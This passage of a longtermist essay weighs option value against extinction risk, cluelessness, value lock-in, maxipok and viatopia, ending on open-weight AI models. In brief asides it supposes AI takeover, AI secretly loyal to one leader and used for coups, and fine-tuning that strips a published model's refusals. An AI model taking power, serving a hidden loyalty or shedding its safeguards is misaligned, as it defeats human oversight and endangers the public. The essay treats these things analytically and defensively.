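Rozendal points out that successors need both the ability and the motivation to change course. A well-organised but selfish civilisation wouldn't use its ability to change course, and a kind one might try to but fail because it was divided between rival powers.

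The invented numbers gave the option a high value because they assumed that even careful successors had a 20% chance of a bad future. Suppose instead that their chance is only 5% and that careless successors have a 95% chance. The overall chance of a bad future is still 32%, and survival without the option is still worth 36. But the option now adds only 3.5, and it can't prevent the other 28.5 of expected loss from bad futures.

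Brauner and Grosse-Holz focus on the option not to settle space, because a civilisation spread over many planets could contain far more happiness or suffering than the Earth ever will. To turn settlement down for moral reasons, successors would have to know what it would be like, have good enough values, and resist strong economic incentives. They would also have to stop every group that wanted to go. If 20 groups could each start alone, and each had an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all would hold back is only 36%. That would cut the option's value in the first example from 14 to about 5.

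The chance to decide later may also be lost. The forum essay quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about risks of extreme suffering, as warning that if space settlement begins before people have finished reflecting, the distances between settlements could make it very hard for them to coordinate on anything afterwards.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with made-up numbers. They imagine someone who is unsure which moral view she would hold after ideal reflection, and equally unsure whether good or indifferent successors will control the future:

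| Moral view after reflection | Indifferent successors | Good successors |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned with preventing bad things | −100 | −10, or 0 with the option |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

If all four combinations are equally likely, the option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25 by removing the −10, but it leaves the −100.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also built a model in which the value of the future had a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, and found that the option to decide later was worth 0.07. If those values follow a bell curve centred on zero, an option that successors always used perfectly would be worth about 0.22, so the successors in the model capture about a third of the possible value. They add that the option is worth more when our doubts are mainly moral, because good successors can work out what to value. Leaving the decision to our successors gains us nothing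 when we doubt that they will be altruistic at all.

An option that somebody else holds can have negative value, which the ministry's option never could. Rozendal notes that a small, determined group might end humanity just when humanity's future looked excellent. A reader commenting on the forum essay adds that even people who reflect carefully may hold values that others find horrifying, such as harsh retribution or a willingness to accept enormous suffering for the sake of greater happiness.

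These objections succeed against premise 2 if "our ability" means the ability of whoever comes later. They are weaker against Bostrom's position. He wanted successors with better judgement, better coordination and uncorrupted values, and as Rozendal acknowledges, he presented survival as necessary for this without claiming that it was enough. Because his definition of existential catastrophe includes lasting dystopia, his argument gives no special priority to preventing extinction. Another reader of the forum essay objected to its title for a similar reason, fearing that people would remember the essay as an attack on option value in general.

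### Making successors wiser

If the option is valuable only when our successors are careful, we could try to make them more careful. In the first example, careful successors are worth 80 and careless ones −20. Raising the probability of careful successors by one percentage point adds 1 to the value of survival, while lowering the risk of extinction by one point adds only 0.5 to the overall expected value. If the two were equally easy, people should work on making successors more careful, unless extinction was already more likely than not.

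Preventing extinction and improving people's values are probably not equally easy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that work against extinction is more urgent and has more leverage, because we know of specific dangers this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them. Somebody who improves people's values today can't be sure that the improvement will last. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still recommend that effective altruists as a group do both.

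Participants in an online debate in March 2025, recorded in *Discussion Thread*, disagreed on the same point. Several thought that improving the future mattered more than preventing extinction but was harder. One was uneasy about shaping the future at all, since visions that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, and preferred to ensure that there was a future, which more moral views recommend. Another replied that the same reasoning counts against preventing extinction, because it suggests that the future will look bad to us.

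*Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* compares reducing extinction risk with working on "optimal reflection", the best process for thinking through everything that might matter to humanity's long-term strategy. In its preliminary model, extra work on such a process has about five times the expected value of extra work on AI safety. The author does not yet endorse that conclusion, and the figure depends on how much a few people can influence a process that hasn't begun.

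### How likely are bad futures?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt that most futures will be bad. Powerful successors might want what we would want after reflection, or things we don't care about, but they are much less likely to want exactly the opposite of what we want. An AI that cared only about making paperclips, for example, would have no particular aversion to people flourishing.

Indifference can still do enormous harm. Factory farming exists because people want cheap meat, though hardly any of them want the animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects like this could outweigh the good that successors do on purpose. But they expect the good to be larger, because people who set out to create happiness will produce far more of it per unit of resources than indifferent people produce suffering by accident.

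Their extrapolation from today's world was less reassuring. They modelled humans taking their present way of life, with its farmed and wild animals, into space. The result was positive when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for a ten-thousandth as much under the first rule and a hundredth as much under the second. Under the second rule, small wild animals, whose lives the model treats as bad on average, outweigh the happy people. Because the sign of the result depends on the choice of weights, the model gives little reason for confidence either way.

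Gloor is more pessimistic. He guesses that a future with nearly the greatest possible happiness is about 40 times less likely than one in which humanity or its successors settle space with much less happiness. But he thinks futures consisting almost entirely of suffering are very rare, and that most would contain both happiness and suffering.

If bad futures are unlikely, survival is worth more, but the option to stop a bad future is worth less because people are less likely to need it. Optimism about the future is therefore a reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't support the argument from option value.

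### Other reasons to survive

Killing everyone would be a catastrophe for the roughly eight billion people now alive, however the long-run future would have turned out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz focus on longer-term reasons, which don't require our successors to stop anything.

They first question whether extinction should count as 0. If humans died out, aliens, another species from Earth or an AI might settle the same part of space, and they would probably share fewer of our values. If extinction led to a 30% chance of a future worth −20, it would be worth −6, and surviving would be better by 56 instead of 50. This matters most to pessimists, because someone who expects human settlement of space to be bad will usually expect settlement by others to be worse. An optimist may think the others would do fairly well.

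Humans might also discover suffering elsewhere that they could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make what they call "wild guesses" that there is a 20% chance the universe already contains things we would care about, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing the harm they found. They also assume that future people spend 40 times as much on good aims as on malicious ones. In expectation, altruists would use nearly 5% of the combined total to reduce existing harm, while malicious people would use about 2.5% to create new harm. If the 20% were 10%, the two would roughly cancel out.

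Brauner and Grosse-Holz's last reason for preventing extinction is that measures against pandemics and nuclear war also prevent disasters that most people would survive, but that could leave civilisation with worse values or start an arms race. They estimate that this benefit is about half as large as the benefit of preventing extinction itself. Many of these measures also make countries cooperate more. But these effects depend on the measure, and someone could achieve them without trying to prevent extinction.

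### If preventing the worst comes first

On a downside-focused view, which gives priority to preventing very bad futures, everything depends on how much a bad future counts. Let a good future still be worth 100 in the first example, and a bad one −B. The chance of a good future is 68%, and the chance of a bad one is 32% without the option and 18% with it. The value of survival is therefore

without the option: 68 − 0.32B

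with the option: 68 − 0.18B

Survival has positive value if B is below about 213 without the option, or below about 378 with it. The option therefore changes the decision only for someone who thinks a bad future is between 2.1 and 3.8 times as bad as a good one is good. Gloor reserves the term "downside-focused" for much stronger views, on which preventing extreme suffering is perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the greatest happiness. At 100 times, B is 10,000 and survival is worth about −1,700 even with the option.

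Some people argue that a credence of only 1% to 20% in the opposite kind of view is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority, since survivors can settle the question later. Gloor thinks this gives the option to decide later far too much weight. He still gives it some weight, because even after long reflection there would be suffering left to prevent, and later discoveries might show that humanity could do more good by acting than anyone now realises.

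After talking to researchers, Gloor puts the chance that a pandemic or nuclear war would only delay the settlement of space at 80–93%, because the survivors would rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make settlement 10–20% more likely, and settlement creates opportunities for suffering on a vast scale. Prevention would also avoid a second attempt at civilisation, which he thinks would probably turn out worse than the first. He concludes, though he says he isn't confident, that the first effect is larger, so preventing these catastrophes may be slightly harmful on a purely downside-focused view.

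Extinction caused by AI is different, because the AI might go on to settle space itself. An AI that didn't care about suffering could create huge numbers of suffering minds as tools or in simulations. Preventing this appeals to people on both sides. Gloor sees the main danger in a near miss, an AI whose goals are almost right. An AI that tried to create as many happy minds as possible, but misunderstood happiness, might do more harm than one with goals that had nothing to do with minds. He therefore favours designs that people can still correct, and ones that avoid the worst outcomes when they fail.

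Gloor still does not recommend making extinction more likely. Most people care deeply about humanity's survival, and he thinks those who disagree should cooperate with them and look for ways to reduce suffering that both sides can support. In the 2025 debate, someone who expected the far future to be bad opposed hastening extinction because it would break a lot of good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even on the most sceptical view they can construct, reducing extinction risk in general looks neutral or unexciting, and reducing the risk from AI probably looks good.

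### Does the argument escape cluelessness?

Both sides have been assigning probabilities to events that may be millions of years away. Cluelessness is the worry that nobody can sensibly estimate an action's long-run effects, or even whether they are good or bad overall. The option-value argument seems to avoid this problem, since we would leave the estimating to better-informed people.

Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, denies that the chance to decide later is a good reason to prevent human extinction. To judge whether preventing extinction is good in the long run, we need a view on whether people will stop farming animals, whether digital minds can suffer, who might replace us, and much else. Buhler argues that weighing all this requires intuitions that the evidence neither supports nor undermines. He sees no reason to trust those intuitions,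 because being right about the far future did not help our ancestors survive.

We also can't assume that the unknown effects of extinction cancel out. There are reasons to think that a civilisation replacing ours would be better, reasons to think it would be worse, and no agreed way to weigh them. By contrast, someone deciding whether to move her hand to the left can ignore the chance of causing a distant hurricane, because she has no more reason to expect one if she moves it than if she keeps it still.

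According to Buhler, the option-value argument needs three assumptions of its own:

1. Later people will be more confident than we are about whether preventing extinction is good or bad.
2. They will be right.
3. The good we do if they approve of survival will outweigh the harm we do if they don't, allowing for their power to correct our mistake.

The first is fairly easy to accept, because knowledge usually grows. The other two are much harder to support. If a bad future is three times as bad as a good one is good, survival in the worked example is worth 14 with a 70% chance of careful successors and −8 with a 60% chance. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show which figure is correct.

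Charbel Raphael, a co-founder of the AI-safety training programme ML4Good, challenged Buhler on this in January 2026. He separated whether we can reduce the chance of extinction from whether we should. On the second question, he argued that extinction ends every chance to correct a mistake, while survival keeps our ability to solve problems. He claimed that this argument is about preserving agency and doesn't depend on adding up welfare across all of history. He also argued that civilisation would collapse if everyone accepted cluelessness and stopped acting, so people need some principle to act on, and preserving options is a good one.

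Buhler replied that preserving agency is good for everyone's welfare only if people will use it well, which is the point in dispute. Someone could value our descendants' existence for its own sake, but would then have to explain why their existence matters regardless of what they do to others. Buhler added that if he accepted the premises of the option-value argument, he wouldn't be clueless in the first place.

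Buhler has the stronger argument. Charbel Raphael is right that extinction and survival differ in reversibility, but that doesn't show which is better. If the long-run value of survival might be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, adding 14 for the option to decide later moves the range to between −986 and 1,014, which still leaves open whether survival is better than extinction. The option-value argument mainly helps someone who is already fairly confident about our successors.

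Cluelessness may still not be the right response to such a wide range. In an earlier discussion of Buhler's post, OscarD compared the problem to an election, where well-informed people disagree about the odds and still act on their best estimates. Buhler answered that some election forecasters have shown that their intuitions are reliable, while nobody has a record of predicting what will be good for the universe until the end of time. A pragmatic objection to cluelessness is that people who act on a best guess do better than people who refuse to compare their options. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) describes the debate over that objection as stalled at an exchange of intuitions. The question remains open, and *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) includes a prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer.

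Buhler prefers to set long-run effects aside. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a decision theory in which one ignores the consequences one is clueless about and acts on the rest. Suppose a donation of bed nets does 10 units of good for children this year, and its effects over the next million years might be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. The total could be positive or negative, so ordinary reasoning about consequences gives no answer. Bracketing sets aside the long-run effects and recommends the donation. Its drawback is that it gives no weight to effects that may be far larger than the benefit to the children, even though nobody believes those effects add up to zero.

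Bracketing doesn't help the option-value argument, because it sets aside effects such as what distant successors might do with the option. It still leaves a strong reason to prevent extinction, because billions of people alive today would otherwise die. But someone who also counts animals would have to include the effect on factory farms, where Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most lives are probably not worth living, so even the near-term total is open to dispute.

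## Can the future be closed off without a catastrophe, and should keeping it open be the aim?

Later generations could live in comfort yet be unable to change arrangements that a small group fixed centuries earlier. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that events in our lifetimes could fix values, institutions or the distribution of power for as long as civilisation lasts. He guesses that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

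An effect must meet three conditions to count as what he calls persistent path-dependence. It could easily not have happened, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes the expected value of the future in a predictable way. The third condition is hard to meet. Jesus's life changed history for two thousand years, but nobody at the time could have predicted how.

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) They count a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. On this definition, rulers can lock in a policy they are free to change but never will. The rise of a dominant power could also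 be a lock-in event. Whether the United States or China came to dominate the world might shape the distant future even if the winner's system of government later changed completely.

### Greater control over the future

Rulers have always had limited control over the future because they die, can't choose their successors' values, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all of these limits.

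Drawing on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, MacAskill describes how a dominant country or alliance might make its constitution last forever. It would train an AGI to enforce the constitution and give it control of the police and the army. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Two countries could make a permanent treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's AI systems would enforce.

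The checking may be harder than it sounds. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about MacAskill's work, said that an AGI would keep meeting new evidence, which could change its concepts and so, in effect, its goals. Suppose the constitution protects "persons", and engineers later invent a new kind of digital mind. The original AGI would know nothing about such minds, but a copy that had studied them might no longer mean by "person" what the founders meant. This makes it doubtful that anyone could lock in a whole moral outlook, though a simple rule about who commands the army would be easier to preserve.

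Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A cure for ageing would have a weaker effect, but it would let the people who held power during the transition to AGI keep it for centuries.

If rulers do die, they could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create citizens who sincerely supported the regime, which would make spying on them unnecessary. The same technology could stop moral change in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If morality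 advances in the same way, parents who made sure their children shared their values would end that progress.

People may also learn to rewrite their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Someone who chose to want to obey a certain teacher, and to keep wanting to, would have no motive to reverse the change.

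### Fewer disruptions

Rulers have also often lost control because new technology, floods, epidemics or simple mistakes upset their plans. MacAskill expects these disruptions to become rarer. A civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face no more upheavals from inventions, and its AI systems could predict most natural disasters and warn leaders before they made a mistake.

Competition is another source of change, and it would weaken if one government or a few people controlled the world. A dictator might still give up power or think hard about morality, but would face no pressure to listen to opposing arguments. MacAskill adds that people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

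Even without a single ruler, the balance of power could freeze if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them, but in space the advantage might be permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, points to the enormous distances between stars, the difficulty of aiming at a target light years away, and the possibility of shielding a star system with clouds of dust. Whoever first acquired a star system might then keep it for good. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the groups that were most powerful at the time would own nearly everything, while auctioning star systems would favour the richest.

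### Regimes that were meant to last

History offers little support for the idea that anyone can permanently entrench their beliefs. MacAskill lists past purges to show that people in power often try, but most of his examples also show them failing. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed it, and Catholics now worship freely in Britain. Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted 12 years. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia but lost power in 1979, and most Cambodians are Buddhists today. Stalin's purges killed about a million people, and the Soviet Union still collapsed in 1991.

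The Albigensian Crusade was more successful. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's campaign against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the crusade did not permanently secure the region for the Catholic Church, because Protestantism spread there in the sixteenth century. Destroying a rival doctrine forever seems to be much easier than preserving one's own.

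MacAskill answers that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably before settling in one slot. That is true, but we know that the ball will settle, and whether history will is the point in dispute. For a regime to last this time, its AI would have to stay loyal through centuries of learning, its rulers or their successors would have to keep wanting the same things, and no rival inside or outside could be strong enough to overthrow it. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of collapse of no more than about one in 1.4 million.

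A government could build up to that reliability over time. MacAskill describes one that is secure for only ten years but uses them to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the risk is 10% in every stage, the government has only about a 6% chance of lasting a billion years, even though each stage is twice as long as the one before. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

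The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that values could be locked in forever, because aliens would probably arrive in roughly a billion years to compete with any ruler of Earth. Even if he is right, a billion years of bad government would still be a serious concern.

### Are futures either excellent or worthless?

If lock-in is possible, Bostrom's maxipok rule may leave out some of the best ways to improve the long-run future. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) pointed out that an existential catastrophe is only the most extreme kind of "trajectory change", a lasting change in how the future unfolds. Smaller changes in values or institutions might last too. Bostrom replied that getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He also suggested that many reasonably good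 civilisations might approach the best possible path over time.

MacAskill and Assadi developed the objection in January 2026. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid one. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing useful and 1 for taking some action. Then:

gain from acting = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely, and it is the only one that Maxipok includes. The second is the benefit of improving the futures in which people avoid a catastrophe.

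MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a future without the government is worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 and the authoritarian control subtracts 5, for a net loss of 4. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice because it lowers the risk of extinction. It would be worth having only if it removed a risk above 5%.

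The example depends on the danger lasting one century. If the risk were 1% a century for six centuries, humanity would have a 94% chance of getting through them. A government that removed the risk for the whole period would then be slightly better than none.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if the second term were always small. That would follow from what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, the assumption that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or about equally excellent, and that nothing we do can produce one in between. They consider three arguments for this assumption.

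Bostrom suggests that civilisations which are good enough will go on to become nearly ideal. Rich people eventually run out of things to buy for themselves, so they might spend most of their money on doing good even if they only weakly wish to. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish wishes have no limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible, and that moral wishes can be mistaken. People might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a favourite god. A reader of *Against Maxipok* replied that people who want to do whatever is right should come to agree as they share evidence. They may, but a dictator who doesn't care what is right would have no reason to join them.

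The next argument is that value may have a fairly low ceiling. Imagine a hundred billion happy, free people on a clean and peaceful Earth. Hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that this future is already close to the best possible. If so, most civilisations that survive might also get close to the best. But suffering doesn't seem to have a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could therefore differ enormously in value, which Dichotomy rules out.

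The last argument is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times as valuable as almost any other, so a future that misses it would be nearly worthless by comparison. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But most people in MacAskill and Assadi's informal polls would not risk a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the argument.

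Even if it is correct, different groups might divide the universe between them. If the group that uses resources best controls 30% of them and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. Raising that group's share to 31% would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. A reader objected that with a vast number of groups, the good and bad ones would average out, and hardly anyone could change the total. This objection works if the groups' values are independent, but is less convincing if most groups inherit their values from a few founding societies on Earth.

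MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok would not be justified even if the effects of everything short of a catastrophe faded over time. An AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation, so someone who thinks nobody can predictably affect how good a civilisation is has no long-term reason to prevent it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz noted that others might also replace us after human extinction. MacAskill puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at over 50%, provided most other mammals survived, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle here at around 50%. Someone who thought these replacements would be as good as us should value preventing extinction about 75% less.

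*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses illustrative numbers to compare preventing catastrophe with improving the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives is worth on average 10% as much as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk would gain 2% of the best future's value (20% of 10%), while making every surviving future ideal would gain 72% (80% of 90%), or 36 times as much. The ratio depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. Someone who expected surviving futures to be worth 80% of the best would gain 16% either way. MacAskill concedes that improving the future may be much harder than preventing catastrophes, and calls this the strongest argument against his view.

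### A defence of maxipok

Maxipok is best defended as a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong. Cotton-Barratt points out in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb. One exception doesn't refute such a rule, which only has to give good answers more often than the alternatives. MacAskill and Assadi show that there can be better actions than those maxipok recommends, but they don't show that people who look for them will do more good.

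Cotton-Barratt also finds plausible a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most of the harmful changes that anyone could lock in would leave the future with less than 10% of its possible value. These changes would already count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would mean preventing them. A permanent 5% loss, like the one in the world-government example, would be unusual.

Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. A reader of *Against Maxipok* thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to lock in.

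MacAskill and Assadi would replace maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events in which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This threshold seems unusable. A diplomat working on a space treaty cannot tell whether it will change the value of the next billion years by 0.1% or a millionth of that, or even whether the change will be for the better. Maxipok at least directs people to dangers they can describe. But it needs an exception for measures that reduce risk slightly while causing a large and lasting loss of freedom. This exception is the most useful part of MacAskill and Assadi's argument.

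### Ways to postpone a permanent choice

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill lists ways to keep options open and warns that many of them may be mistaken or even harmful.

MacAskill starts with preventing autocracy. A general who plans a coup today needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, but AI systems loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, would remove that obstacle. He suggests designing AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and buying military AI from several suppliers. He also wants to stop any single country from dominating the world, because even a democracy could become an autocracy once its government no longer needed people to work or fight. Some of these aims conflict, since faster AI development in democracies might keep autocracies from dominating but could also contribute to an arms race.

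A country or company that seized the resources of the solar system could gain up to a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, and might outgrow all its rivals without violence. MacAskill proposes restrictions that would take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. New treaties could also include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Hardly anyone would object today, because few people expect to make the journey. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises the concern that treaties signed now could be worse than the ones superintelligence would later help us write.

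The risk of closing off the future is a reason to give laws and treaties an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should end unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing. He gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements came into force four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join a project led by the United States.

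MacAskill's broadest proposal is to slow the "intelligence explosion", when AI might improve itself so quickly that decades of progress happen in a few years or less. He is hopeful that countries can cooperate on this, even though each may fear that a rival will race ahead if it slows down. Leaders rarely want an upheaval that could remove them, and countries that can monitor each other can reward restraint year after year. The United States might also persuade China to let it lead by promising to share the benefits. He argues that getting 80% of very large benefits is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of them and a 20% chance of getting none. But he recognises that letting one country lead could produce the concentration of power he wants to prevent.

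### Viatopia and the long reflection

These proposals postpone decisions without specifying a use for the extra time. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager even if she doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life.

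MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society. Past utopias often look dreadful to later generations, and he expects ours would too. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", the policy of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, it doesn't help us decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so that we can become wiser first.

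His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. People would also need the motivation to reflect on their values and a form of debate in which better arguments tend to persuade people. Keeping a wide variety of futures possible is only one item on the list. Another is enough stability that no one could easily overturn these arrangements, so a viatopia would itself involve some lock-in.

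The long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord promoted earlier, is one version of viatopia. Humanity would first make itself safe, then work out what is valuable before attempting anything like settling space. Ord suggested that this might take "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Hanson (2021) rejected the proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. A participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thought the disagreement was about values, because Hanson does not strongly want to make the distant future good by present human standards.

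Even people who want that might doubt that reflection would achieve it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Long lives could make this worse if ethics, like science in Planck's remark, advances as older generations die, because the people reflecting in year 900 might be the ones who began. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are currently too bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and too unaware of this, to be ready for very powerful technology. Fixing these flaws would take a long time and might not succeed. On that view, even a well-run debate could confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

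### Is an open future the right aim?

An open future includes every terrible outcome that nobody has yet ruled out. A society with ten possible futures, nine of them tyrannies and one a paradise, has more options than a society choosing between two pleasant futures, but it is hardly better off. As Croy argued about technology, counting options is of little use without some idea of their worth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people could lock in a decent future worth 60 or leave the choice to their successors, who will bring about either an excellent future worth 100 or a terrible one worth −100. Leaving the choice open is better only if the chance of the excellent future is above 80%. If people could first rule out the terrible future and replace it with one worth 0, that threshold would fall to 60%. Ruling out the worst options therefore strengthens the case for keeping the others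 open.

This raises the question of which options to close. Elizabeth I, for example, thought the Catholic Mass should be closed off. It would be safer to close only those options that nearly every moral view rejects, such as slavery or torture for entertainment. Even then, whoever wrote a permanent rule against slavery would have to define it for kinds of minds that don't exist yet.

Some good commitments work only if they are binding. A minority gains little from a right that the majority can let lapse after 20 years. Sunstein's precommitment value applies here, and it puts two of MacAskill's proposals in conflict. He wants the United States to promise China a share of the benefits of superintelligence, but he also wants major agreements to be temporary. Renegotiation helps whichever side has grown stronger. If the promise expired after the United States had become overwhelmingly powerful,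 China would have to renegotiate with nothing to bargain with, and its leaders would know this before they signed.

The effect of an expiry date also depends on what happens after it passes. If a ban on claiming other star systems lapses because governments can't agree on a replacement, a race to claim them could follow, and the winners might keep what they took forever. An interim agreement would be safer if it stayed in force until the parties agreed on a new one, but then any party that liked the old terms could preserve them by refusing to agree.

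The most serious difficulty is enforcement. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. Such a power would closely resemble the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example. It would also be ideally placed to reach lock-in escape velocity, because it could use each period of authority to secure a longer one.

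A narrower ban, only on leaving the solar system, would need a less powerful enforcer, since people could still argue, trade and invent as they liked. But MacAskill estimates that an advanced civilisation could send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to all the other galaxies within reach, with the energy the sun gives off in minutes or hours. A single group would need far less to reach a few nearby stars, so the enforcer would have to watch everyone capable of a launch for as long as the reflection lasted.

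## How do open AI models, mirror bacteria and solar geoengineering compare on these criteria?

Three technologies raise the concern that one group could take a step nobody else could undo: AI models that anyone can download, bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. People around the world already use downloadable models, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium or deployed solar geoengineering on a scale that would change the climate.

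Open AI models, mirror bacteria and solar geoengineering differ in whether people can stop the technology, whether they can undo its harm, how soon they would notice that harm, who could take the irreversible step alone, and what people lose by waiting.

### AI models that anyone can download

A language model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and determine what the model writes. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send questions to the model, while others publish the weights as files. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the model. OpenAI followed in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss, the smaller of which runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, published in January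 2026, is far too big for a laptop, but anyone can rent a server to run it.

A company that hosts a model can correct it quickly, suspend a customer who misuses it, or switch it off. It can do none of this to copies of weights it has published. It can take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it and pass it on.

Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little extra training, called fine-tuning, can often undo this. The developer does not see how people use their copies, so it may learn of misuse only when victims or the police do. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that many governments support, described all these problems in February 2026.

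The permanence of open models is an advantage for many users. A hospital can run a published model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. A firm in Nairobi can fine-tune a model to write better Swahili, knowing that no supplier can withdraw it. Researchers can examine the weights to study how the model works. They can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, which is often impossible with a hosted model because the company has changed or retired it.

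Developers can also widen access in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake text. It saw no strong evidence of misuse and published the largest that November. Developers now more often start by hosting the model themselves, so they can withdraw access later. Sharing the weights, even with a few trusted people, is much harder to reverse. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

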